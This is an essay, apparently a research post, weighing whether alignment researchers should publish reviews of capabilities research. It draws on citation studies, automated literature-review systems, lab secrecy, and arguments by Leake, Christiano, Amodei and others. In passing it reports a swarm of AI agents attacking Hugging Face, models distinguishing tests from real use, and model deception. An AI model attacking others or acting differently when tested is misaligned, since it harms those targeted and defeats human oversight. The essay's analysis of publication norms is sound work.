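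The first participant doubted that Gwern accounted for more than 1% of the variance in capabilities, and thought it was probably not even 0.1%. They argued that if an effect that small counts as substantial, a thousand others might too, and the word would mean little. Another participant replied that almost no individual accounts for 0.1%, so by that standard nearly everyone in AI is unimportant, including the people who build the models.

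The two sides disagreed less than it seems, because a person can be named by many researchers and still account for a tiny share of what the whole field achieves. Nobody explained what "variance in capabilities" would mean for one person, but if it is treated as a share of a year's progress, 0.1% is about nine hours and 1% is about three and a half days. Three and a half days would be a remarkable contribution from one man's website, but it would be a small harm to weigh against a review that did alignment research any real good.

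The evidence is thin. The participant who raised Gwern's name didn't say how many researchers had mentioned him or what they had learned from him. An influence might be a technique someone later used or the reason they entered the field. Gwern is also an extreme case, because he has written for many years, has many readers, and is known partly for an original argument about scale. An ordinary annotated reading list has none of these advantages. If his total effect is below 1%, the effect of one such list must be far smaller.

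The participant who cited Gwern made a better argument about norms. A publishing norm applies to many people at once, and this participant guessed that norms like those under discussion could change the speed of capabilities research by about 10%, though nobody offered evidence for that figure. The other participant agreed that norms could have a substantial effect but thought the proposed ones would do more harm than good. Even so, a precaution can be pointless for one reviewer and worthwhile for a whole community, because small effects add up.

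### The value of a clear explanation

The same two people also argued about whether Chris Olah's articles on how neural networks work make people better engineers. Olah, the corresponding author of the induction heads paper, is widely admired for the clarity of these articles, and lecturers often assign them in machine learning courses. One participant took their use in courses as a sign that they do make people better engineers. The other thought that courses favour material that is interesting and well presented, and that working engineers get more from advice on debugging and software libraries.

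They discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's interpretability articles would make the top ten if someone asked good engineers what to read. The sceptic offered even odds that none would, and privately put the chance at about four to one. The person arguing for Olah's influence wanted two-to-one odds to take the other side, so even they weren't confident of winning, though they considered the top ten a high bar. Neither seems to have run the survey.

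Another participant went through Olah's earlier work and found little that could have sped anyone up. This participant thought that the articles on vision had not improved vision models, that transformers had made the articles on recurrent networks irrelevant, and that a Stanford course already offered a similar explanation of how networks learn. This is a fair way to judge whether each article made a difference, but it misses what readers carry over from one kind of network to another. The believer pointed out that people still describe language models in terms borrowed from vision research, which suggests influence but not that anyone built a better model because of it.

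### When several people find the same idea

The strongest evidence against a large speed-up is simultaneous discovery. If several groups find an idea at about the same time, whoever publicises it can have made it available only slightly sooner.

Chain-of-thought prompting means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which often improves the answer. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was at OpenAI when it released GPT-3 in 2020, writes that people outside the company came up with the technique independently several times within two months of the release. He adds that OpenAI staff had discussed it before the model was trained. He also mentions LangChain and AutoGPT, two early tools for getting language models to carry out tasks in many steps. In his view, people invented such tools several times,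 and the tools became popular before they worked well.

Christiano's account is first-hand, at least for what happened at OpenAI, but he doesn't list the separate discoveries. He was also arguing for sharing more information about what models can do. The claim is still believable, because chain-of-thought prompting is easy to discover by accident. Anyone with access to the model could try it by typing a different question.

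The paper that made the technique famous, by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, came out in January 2022, more than a year and a half after GPT-3. For most of that time the idea was available, but few people used it. Christiano attributes this to limited access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well. If so, a review recommending it in 2020 would have had little effect, because readers would have had no good model to try it on.

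Some researchers may also have had a use for chain-of-thought prompting but never come across it, and a good review would have helped them. Its independent discovery shows that no particular person was needed to invent it, but reviewers spread techniques that already exist, and this one spread slowly.

Some ideas are harder to find. Kaplan's mistaken rule for dividing a training budget appeared in January 2020, and the Chinchilla paper didn't correct it until March 2022, even though the leading labs had strong financial reasons to notice the error sooner. Checking the rule meant training many models, whereas checking a prompt takes a minute. Simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence that publicising easily tested tricks does little harm, but weaker evidence about results that take many training runs to reproduce. A reliable summary saves the most work on those results.

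### What review articles do to the papers they cite

Sociologists have studied reviews far more systematically than AI researchers have. In *Creative Destruction* (2021), Peter McMahan and Daniel McFarland used millions of journal articles to study what happens to research after a formal review article covers it. They looked at how often later authors cited each paper and which papers those authors cited together.

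Most papers' citations fell sharply after a review cited them, because later authors cited the review instead. The few papers that did unusually well connected separate clusters of research on a topic, and together with the review they came to represent the topic as a whole.

This is the best evidence that reviews change what a field pays attention to, as the idea of an attention hazard requires. It is consistent with selection, because a few papers gain attention at the expense of the rest, and with combination, because those few papers link separate lines of work. A capabilities review that had the same effect would give its readers a simpler picture of the field and a short list of papers to start from.

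Citations, however, record credit rather than use. An engineer who learns a method from a review may cite only the review, so a paper can lose citations while its ideas spread faster. Citation counts also don't measure whether a field solved its problems any sooner, and a review might even slow a field down by fixing attention on the wrong papers. Formal reviews in academic journals have an authority that a forum post lacks, so an alignment researcher's reading list probably has a much weaker effect.

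### Connections that nobody had made

Swanson's proposal to treat Raynaud's syndrome with fish oil is the clearest example of a discovery made entirely from published papers. In 1986 he noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil affects the blood, for instance by making it less viscous. Another group reported abnormalities in the blood of people with Raynaud's that fish oil might relieve. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson called this kind of hidden connection "undiscovered public knowledge".

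A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients with Raynaud's, but only those whose condition was not caused by another illness. Swanson's idea was therefore partly right, and he had reached it without a laboratory. This shows that a set of public papers can reveal something that none of them contains separately.

Swanson looked for pairs of literatures with no contact between them, and medicine in the 1980s was large and divided into specialities. Machine learning researchers mostly read the same conference papers and preprints, so they have probably missed fewer obvious connections. Gaps are most likely between machine learning and other subjects. State space models, for example, came from control engineering. An alignment researcher who reads widely could find a similar connection, but most reviews stay within one field.

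### What a capable team can do without a review

In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had young physicists try to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. Three took part over the course of the project, all with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work. The laboratory concluded that they had arrived at a credible design.

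Both sides of the argument about reviews can use this result. The physicists succeeded without anyone's summary, which supports the objection that everything is already public. A lab with many experienced engineers should find it even easier to work through the literature on its own subject. But the physicists took years, and some of that time must have gone into finding the relevant papers and deciding which to trust. A good review would have reduced that work. The experiment had no second team with a review, so it didn't measure by how much.

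The comparison with AI is also loose because the physicists had a fixed goal that they knew was possible, since others had already reached it, while capabilities researchers are often trying to do things that nobody has done. The published literature may not contain the answer they need, however well someone organises it.

### Grading the evidence

None of these cases measures the effect of a capabilities review written for alignment purposes. The citation study has by far the best data, but it measures attention rather than progress. There is a documented path from safety research to H3, a capabilities result, but no way to tell when that result would otherwise have arrived. Gwern's work most resembles a review, and the only evidence of its effect is the recollections of people who had spoken to some researchers. It is reasonable to believe that reviews can speed others up and that most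 do so very little, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

A direct test would not be especially difficult. A reviewer could gather twice as many little-known papers as a review has room for, include a random half, and check a year or two later how often other researchers had used the techniques in each half. The difference would be the effect of being included. The test would publicise the papers it included, so it would be wise to start with techniques that matter very little.

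## Does a human-written review still matter when AI systems read the literature?

Reviews used to be valuable partly because reading takes so long. An AI system can now search millions of papers and write a summary with references for a few cents, so a developer who wants to know what others have tried doesn't need to wait for an alignment researcher to write it up. This removes most of the hazard of publishing a plain summary, but less of the hazard of publishing good judgements about which claims will hold up in a large model, because AI systems are still much better at reporting claims than at making those judgements.

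### How an automated literature review works

The guide *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists three main approaches to finding papers. A system can search by meaning instead of exact keywords, or follow citations from one paper to the next. The third approach uses an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps, to search, read and decide what to look for next.

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, split into passages of 250 words. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way and retrieves the 100 closest passages. It also searches the web and an academic search engine, where it takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword.

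A second model then reads the question alongside each passage and ranks the passages by relevance. The ranking gives some extra weight to highly cited papers and allows at most three passages from any paper. For questions that span several papers, a language model writes a draft from the top ten passages. It criticises the draft, searches again if something is missing, revises, and then checks that the claims have supporting citations.

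Searching the literature greatly reduces invented citations. When Asai and colleagues asked language models to answer from memory, 78% to 98% of the papers the models cited didn't exist. The smaller version of OpenScholar, which searches the literature, invented none. Answering a question with OpenScholar cost between a third of a cent and five cents, depending on the language model, while human experts spent nearly an hour on each answer.

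The weight AI systems give to citations puts obscure capabilities papers at a disadvantage, and those are the papers where a human reviewer can still make a difference.

### How the results compare with experts' work

Asai and colleagues had 16 experts compare OpenScholar's answers with 108 answers written by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. The experts preferred the version built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 70% of the time, and the smaller version 51% of the time. They preferred GPT-4o without the search 32% of the time. OpenScholar's advantage came mostly from broader coverage. Its answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, but when the team shortened a sample of them to about human length, the experts still judged them as good or better in 75% of cases. Some experts complained that the system cited outdated papers or missed the most representative ones.

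In February 2026, Ai2 reported in *Now in Nature* that *Nature* had accepted the OpenScholar paper. Ai2, a research institute, helped build OpenScholar and has since developed it into a report-writing tool called Asta. It is also extending the approach with Deep Research Tulu, which searches in several steps.

Other evaluations set a harder task, and most of the systems did worse. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that experts cite in full surveys. The best of seven agents found 21% of them. In a repeat with three newer agents, the best found 25%, but these agents improved mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their accuracy. Some of the gap may reflect reasonable differences of opinion, since two experts are unlikely to choose identical references. But in the main test, fewer than a third of the papers each agent listed were among the experts' choices, and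 most of the rest were peripheral.

In *LitReview Arena* (2026), human drafts scored higher than two specialised systems from 2025 on all five criteria. The gap was smallest for structure, where the human drafts scored 1,880 points and the better system 1,868. General-purpose language models averaged about 1,260. The developers of another system report the opposite in *DeepSurvey* (2026), where experts preferred its surveys to human-written ones, by 83% for overall quality and 100% for depth. Those are a developer's figures for its own product, and they are hard to reconcile with the other two evaluations.

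Evidence suggests AI systems can already match an expert who has an hour to answer a specific question, but it is still disputed whether they can match one who spends months on a survey. Most annotated reading lists on forums are closer to an hour's work than to a months-long survey, so as summaries they give a developer little that a quick search wouldn't.

### Telling which results will hold up

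A summary can report the literature accurately and still mislead. For example, an AI system that had read everything published by 2021 would have repeated Kaplan's mistaken scaling rule, because only new training runs could show that the rule was wrong.

AI systems can now do some of this checking. A test called CORE-Bench measures whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code on its data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from reproducing about 20% of the results in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. Rerunning the code catches results that can't be reproduced even in their original setup. But the changes that Narang and colleagues tested mostly failed in a different codebase, and rerunning the original code can't reveal that.

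A harder test is to give an agent a research question that has no published answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as if they were submissions to a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

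The agents read the literature fairly well. The graders were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the graders had started with. But the finished papers engaged only shallowly with earlier work, citing 36 and 16 references, compared with 69 and 52 in the originals. The agents also abandoned their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

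The two agents were poor at setting priorities. The AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the flaws that the human graders considered most serious, but buried them among minor complaints, and the agents then treated all the complaints as about equally important. A good capabilities review shows which flaws matter most. Such agents might not use it well, though, because when the AI reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one.

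The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems, though Kirgis and colleagues still plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Machine judgement may be improving quickly. According to Anthropic figures reported second-hand by gentic.news, its best model chose a better next step in a research session than the human did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project already under way is probably easier than predicting which new method will work at a hundred times the scale.

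OpenAI also leaves the larger research judgements to people, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which says that staff still "judge which ideas and results to pursue". High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's coding agents produced, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Outsiders can't check these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

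Human judgement isn't especially reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The results indicate that a rerun of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A reviewer who has only read the papers and relies on taste may therefore have a small advantage over a machine. Someone who has tried the methods and seen which ones fail has a larger advantage.

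Most of those failures are never published. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) attributes this to the effort of finding them, which used to be greater than the effort of trying the method again. Language models can search with so little effort that publishing failures may now be worthwhile. A paragraph in a capabilities review about six methods the reviewer couldn't get to work is therefore more useful to developers than it used to be. Language models couldn't have found that information anywhere else, and once it is public they can give it to anyone about to try one of the six.

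### When the reader is an agent

If an agent can produce an equivalent summary for five cents, publishing one saves the agent only about five cents. A reviewer's judgement could have more effect when AI systems read the literature, because many agents can retrieve it at once, later models can learn it in training, and developers can test it sooner.

DeepSurvey's developers ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring the first of these. They gave a coding agent a survey as its only source of literature and compared its performance with different surveys. The agent did best with the survey DeepSurvey wrote, ahead of those by humans and by other systems, so the survey an agent reads can affect what it achieves.

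Where a reviewer publishes also matters. OpenScholar restricts its web search to academic sites and would probably miss a LessWrong post, whereas the agents in the Kirgis study could browse the open web. Even a long review in an academic archive can supply only three of the ten passages OpenScholar uses to write an answer. But McMahan and McFarland found that review articles tend to collect citations that would otherwise have gone to the papers they cover, and OpenScholar ranks papers with more citations higher.

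Agents that rely on the same review will also share its mistakes. The reading list's wrong verdict on differential privacy could mislead only the people who read it, but if thousands of agents retrieved a similar verdict on a useful capabilities technique, they might all pass over it, which could slow capabilities research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of 41 million papers in which AI use correlated with more output, more citations and narrower topics. The correlation doesn't show that AI use pushes researchers towards the same topics, but if it does, a review that draws their attention to an obscure paper could have more effect than it used to.

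Reviews can also enter training data. An author can correct or delete a forum post, but can't remove it from a model that has already been trained on it, so anyone worried about this has to keep the text away from automated collection from the start. One review is a tiny part of a large model's training data, and its influence is probably tiny too. Asai and colleagues trained their small model partly on machine-written answers to literature questions, and its correctness score rose from 49.4 to 51.3 and its citation score from 42.3 to 47.9. But the training was meant to teach the model how to write a review, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model also picks up a reviewer's opinions about which techniques work.

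The clearest change is in the speed of testing. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025. These are the company's own figures, and OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. A lab working like this could try a suggestion from a review much sooner than a year earlier.

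Faster testing also makes it less valuable to be told which methods work, but only up to a point. If each test uses as much computation as Zhao and colleagues' smaller runs, a review that spares its reader nine failures still saves about 1,150 chip-hours, plus the engineers' time. Agents can take over most of the engineers' work, but the failed runs still use as much computation. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. A shortlist would then be valuable mainly for the computation it saves, which is trivial for small models but very large for methods that developers can test only at scale.

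### What the laboratories no longer publish

Human and AI reviewers can review only what is public, and some leading developers have become more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com summary of the report, the company now holds back certain papers for six months and requires researchers to get several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that researchers may not publish papers that reveal secrets about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

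All these accounts go back to one newspaper investigation, which drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind is apparently not alone, as Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies across the field keeping research private that they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy. Most of the scientists who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures, had moved to other work within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. That story is about staff and strategy and gives no reason to think that the publication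 rules have loosened.

It is hard to tell how much research companies now withhold. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers at top AI conferences with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, with a decline after 2020. According to the study, the decline may reflect a move to preprints or cuts in spending, and the data end well before the reported changes at DeepMind. The number of papers would also be a poor measure if a few innovations account for most of the progress, as Gundlach and colleagues found, because a company could publish hundreds of papers a year and hold back only the most important ones.

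This kind of secrecy makes a review of open papers more useful to followers relative to leading developers. The leaders also have their own unpublished results, whereas the public literature may be nearly everything a follower has to go on. An embargo widens the difference. When DeepMind publishes a paper after six months, Google has already had that time to use the method, and a review that draws attention to it can only help other companies catch up. This argument is inferred from what each group knows, and it has exceptions, such as ideas from other subjects that a leading developer has overlooked.

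The objection that everything is already public doesn't apply to a review that reveals a laboratory's unpublished methods. The reviewer may have worked at the laboratory or heard about a method at a conference. No search system could have found the method in a paper, so the review's counterfactual effect could be large. Rival leading developers are likely to gain most, since they have the staff and computing power to use the method straight away. In Bostrom's terms, such a review is a data hazard or an idea hazard.

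A reviewer can unintentionally reveal private experimental results. Suppose an alignment researcher at a leading company reviews ten published techniques and writes that nine are interesting but the tenth "doesn't survive scaling". If no public experiment shows this, readers can guess that the company has run one. The researcher has then given competitors the result of an expensive private test, even though the review cites only public papers.

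## When do the benefits of publishing outweigh the risk?

A review that reveals a company's private test result is clearly wrong to publish, because it breaks a confidence. Most capabilities reviews contain only public research and the reviewer's opinions about it, and alignment researchers disagree about whether to publish those. Some think that almost nothing about AI should appear in public, while others think that the benefits of openness far outweigh the harms. Both sides accept that a publication can help capabilities research, but they disagree about how much it helps and how to weigh that against the benefit to alignment.

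### The case for near-total restraint

Leake, a co-founder of the alignment research organisation Orthogonal, wants ideas and results about AI shared only privately among trusted alignment researchers. The argument rests on differential progress. Alignment researchers have to succeed before capabilities researchers build something dangerous, so an author should ask whether a text helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

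Leake thought very few texts would pass this test. A tool that makes AI easier to understand or more helpful is useful to anyone building AI, whatever they plan to do with it. Leake also suspected that people who focus on alignment tend to reason better and so already have more of the ideas they need. If so, a new idea would help capabilities researchers more than alignment researchers.

The part of Leake's argument most relevant to reviews is a reply to people who say they are only repeating what is already public. Leake answered that publicity is a matter of degree, and that if an idea has spread 85% of the way, an author shouldn't push it to 87%. Hardly anyone pays attention to exactly the ideas that would help them most, so a reminder can do harm even when it contains nothing new. Labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't help either, because readers can infer from the label that the idea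 is powerful. The argument turns Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard into a rule for authors.

Leake is right that "public" is a matter of degree, but the effect of those two percentage points depends on who the extra readers are. They might include one well-funded newcomer, or they might all be students.

Leake's argument about small effects is harder to accept. Leake holds that when a text helps capabilities more than alignment, the size of the difference hardly matters, because the total risk depends on many small contributions. That would be correct if authors knew which side a text helped more, but they have to guess, and when both effects are tiny the guess may be little better than chance. A rule against publishing in such cases would suppress about as many good texts as bad ones, unless most texts are harmful to begin with, as Leake believes. Leake has sounded less certain elsewhere,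 calling it an open question whether spreading insights about AI does net harm and leaning "towards yes". In the discussion of the post, Leake also said that one aim was to make people weigh the decision, since many publish by default.

One commenter objected that ideas by themselves are worth little, because capabilities researchers see far too many of them and ignore any that lack strong experimental evidence or the endorsement of someone they respect. In the commenter's view, these researchers need to know which ideas are correct. The commenter meant this as a defence of open discussion, and it does make speculative posts look fairly harmless. But it also counts against some reviews, because a reviewer who verifies or endorses published methods helps capabilities researchers identify the correct ideas.

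### Christiano's case for openness

Christiano wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* in 2023 at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tested AI systems for dangerous abilities. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from accelerating AI progress, and he didn't claim to have made a complete argument for it.

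The benefits Christiano had in mind come from people no longer underestimating AI. A developer that underestimates its own model may spend too little on security, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to evidence of dangerous abilities. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

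He expected publishing to do little harm, for several reasons. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published test results mostly inform everyone else. The developers keenest to go faster are also short of computing power, money and trained staff, and making more people enthusiastic does little to fix those shortages.

These reasons don't apply well to a survey of training methods. A government would learn little from one about what models can do, and the people best placed to use it are already building models. Christiano was writing about tests, their results, and the strengths and weaknesses of language model agents. He included details of agent design only where they might be small improvements and were hard to separate from the test results. A reader made a similar distinction in a comment under the post, writing that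 evaluations are good to share, techniques for training the underlying model are bad to share, and ways of getting more out of an existing model are fine or even good to share.

His estimate therefore supports publishing a review of what current systems can do, but it doesn't cover a review of how to train better ones. Even ARC Evals was more cautious than he advised. It had just published some of its work on GPT-4 and Claude without transcripts or details of the agents it had tested.

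### A day now against a day later

Christiano also argued that a day of acceleration does less harm than it seems. If developers make the easy improvements to agents now, those improvements won't be available later, when there is more money to invest, and progress will then be slower than it otherwise would have been. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would later delay it by half a day.

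He thought that the later time would also be more valuable. Once AI systems are very powerful, researchers can study dangerous behaviour in systems much closer to the ones that worry them, and governments pay more attention. His guess was that a day at that stage is worth about two of the days available in 2023. Counting in 2023 days, acceleration by one day therefore has a net value of

−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.

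At these values, the acceleration's gains and losses cancel out. But Christiano was sympathetic to returns from 0 to 0.9 days. A return of 0 gives a net loss of one day, while a return of 0.9 gives a net gain of 0.8 days (−1 + 0.9 × 2). He also said that a later day might be worth much more than two earlier days, and he expected time for policy work to double in value several more times. The table shows how the result varies with both guesses.

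| Value of a later day | Return of 0 | Return of 0.5 | Return of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no more than a day now) | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 (Christiano's guess) | −1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 4 (one further doubling) | −1 | +1 | +2.6 |

Christiano strongly discouraged anyone from trying to speed up agents for the sake of safety, partly because capabilities researchers would find the improvements anyway.

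The return also depends on what is accelerated. If every kind of AI progress moved forward by one day, powerful AI would arrive one day sooner and none of that time would be recovered, so the average return is zero. Christiano reasoned that neglected areas have above-average returns because investment in them can still grow easily, while areas that already receive a lot of money have below-average returns. He thought the return was probably above zero for all software and well below zero for computer chips, which would mean that advancing chips by a day brings powerful AI forward by more than a day.

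Training methods are software, so a review of them should have a positive return. But Christiano thought this effect mattered more for agents than for making models more efficient. If the return were 0.2, a hypothetical figure, each day of acceleration would cause a net loss of 0.6 days. Agents are no longer neglected either, so by his reasoning a return of half a day is probably now too high an estimate even for them.

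The calculation gives the loss per day of acceleration but doesn't estimate how much a review speeds anything up. A review that brings powerful AI forward by an hour loses at most about an hour, unless the return is negative.

### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According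 to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, but still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026) replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible. They disagree about how much time alignment needs, but both value extra time highly.

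If they are right, Christiano was correct to expect that time would become more valuable, which makes the trade he described less attractive now. In 2023 a developer could give up a less valuable day and get back part of a more valuable one. If the more valuable period has already begun, acceleration uses up a day that may be worth as much as any later one. The top row of the table then applies, and every return in Christiano's range gives a loss.

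Even if time is very valuable, it doesn't follow that a review loses any. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither reason concerns what alignment researchers read. The lower of the two limits suggested for Gwern's influence was about nine hours, and a one-year slowdown would gain about a thousand times as much time.

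However, if the leading companies slow down and their followers don't, a review that helps the followers catch up would shrink the lead that lets the leaders hold back. This is speculative, but it is a reason to consider how followers might use a review, as well as leaders. Amodei also expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once they are published. This is a reason to publish reviews of safety techniques, but it gives little support to publishing reviews of faster training.

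### Two conclusions from the size of the field

Far fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities, and people use this fact to argue both for and against publishing. Leake concludes that most of the people who could use a published idea will use it for capabilities. A commenter on a post about interpretability research concludes that publishing is very good for relative progress, because so few people work on interpretability and so many work on capabilities.

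Another commenter, replying to Leake, illustrated the second view with rough numbers. If capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one, and the two groups are equally able, then moving everyone in safety to capabilities would speed up capabilities research by less than 10%. The commenter compared this with a case in which safety researchers stay in safety but stop publishing, and this slows safety research by 50%.

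The 50% is only an assumption, and the 10% holds only if safety researchers' ideas are no more useful to capabilities than other people's. The commenter accepted that the argument would fail if safety research were much better at producing capable, profitable systems than research meant to produce them. Someone else offered training from human feedback as an example, because it helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a popular product, but the commenter doubted that it was a good one. H3 is a smaller and better-documented case of the same kind.

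A review can save capabilities researchers more total time than alignment researchers and still speed up both fields in the same proportion. Suppose there are 500 alignment researchers and 5,000 capabilities researchers, a tenth of each field reads the review, and each reader saves one week. Alignment researchers save 50 weeks in total and capabilities researchers save 500, but both fields save a tenth of a week per member.

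Now suppose the review appears where mostly alignment researchers will see it, and 40% of them read it but only 2% of capabilities researchers do. Alignment researchers save 200 weeks in total and capabilities researchers save 100. On average, each alignment researcher saves twenty times as much time as each capabilities researcher.

The size of the field doesn't settle whether publishing is worth the risk. Leake's conclusion holds only if capabilities researchers read the text at least as widely as alignment researchers do or gain more from each reading, which is probably true of a list of training tricks that spreads across social media. The opposite conclusion holds only if the text reaches a larger share of alignment researchers or is more useful to them, which is probably true of a post on an alignment forum about how models fail.

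Speeding up alignment and capabilities research in the same proportion would also do harm. Alignment researchers would have completed the same share of their work when powerful AI arrived, but governments would have had less time to prepare. Leake also thinks that alignment involves more sequential steps than capabilities research. If so, saving each researcher working hours might not make up for the lost calendar time.

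### Who can act on the knowledge

Whether readers can act on a text matters as much as how many readers it has. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people trying to prevent misuse.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway, or if they can't apply it. Attackers skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". For an obscure training method, a well-funded newcomer would clearly fall in this range.

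Publication helps defenders only if a good defence exists and they can put it in place. They usually can with software flaws, because programmers often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to everyone. Publishing a software flaw therefore tends to help defence once the software's maker has had time to respond. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and owners had no simple, completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

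Shevlane and Dafoe thought misuse of AI was generally harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and it is hard to stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out every other benefit of publishing, so their conclusion is only one input to a decision about whether to publish.

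Their framework needs some adapting, since capabilities researchers aren't attackers. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that it could also cover people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of its risks. The main defence is then to fix the technology itself. For a capabilities review, the defenders are mostly alignment researchers, so it helps to ask what they could fix after reading it. A review of how a training method goes wrong gives them problems to work on. A list of settings that make training cheaper is more like the centrifuge design, because it is directly useful to developers but usually not to alignment researchers.

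Shevlane and Dafoe also reject two common excuses for publishing: that another group would soon publish the same thing, and that the existing literature already contains most of it. They say authors should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good answer to a reviewer who says that somebody else will write the review anyway, because every reviewer could say the same. It is a weaker answer to the second excuse, because the papers would still be public if all alignment researchers stopped writing reviews. Even a field-wide rule could prevent only what the reviews add.

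### Deciding case by case

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, argue that the decision should be made case by case, based on how much the work helps alignment and how easily others could use it for capabilities. They consider fundamental insights into neural networks the riskiest, because these can change how developers design and train models. Methods for detecting what a network has learned carry less risk, and further evidence for an earlier finding carries very little. By this standard, a review that makes a new and correct connection between several methods needs much more care than one that repeats familiar results, which is close to harmless.

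Hobbhahn and Chan give two reasons why a good record so far is not very reassuring. A few publications probably account for most of the effect, so an author who has published five minor pieces without causing harm has learned little about what a major one would do. They also suspect that interpretability will become useful for capabilities at about the same rate as for alignment. If so, interpretability may have done little harm because it doesn't work very well yet.

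One recommendation is to show work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people first. An author may lose less by this than it seems, because most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group of researchers working on similar problems. A wide audience mainly helps the author's career and attracts new people to the field.

Hobbhahn and Chan also asked other researchers for their opinions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, said he would ideally like a large interpretability community that shares its research freely among its members, withholds it from everyone else, and doesn't use it to advance capabilities. In a separate post, he explained why he wasn't asking for this yet. He guessed that interpretability researchers weren't close to findings that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy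 would slow the growth of a field that needs to grow. But he thought that if the research went well enough to matter, it would produce serious capability improvements before it made AI safe, and that researchers would have to start working in private before those improvements arrived. He thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private than interpretability research.

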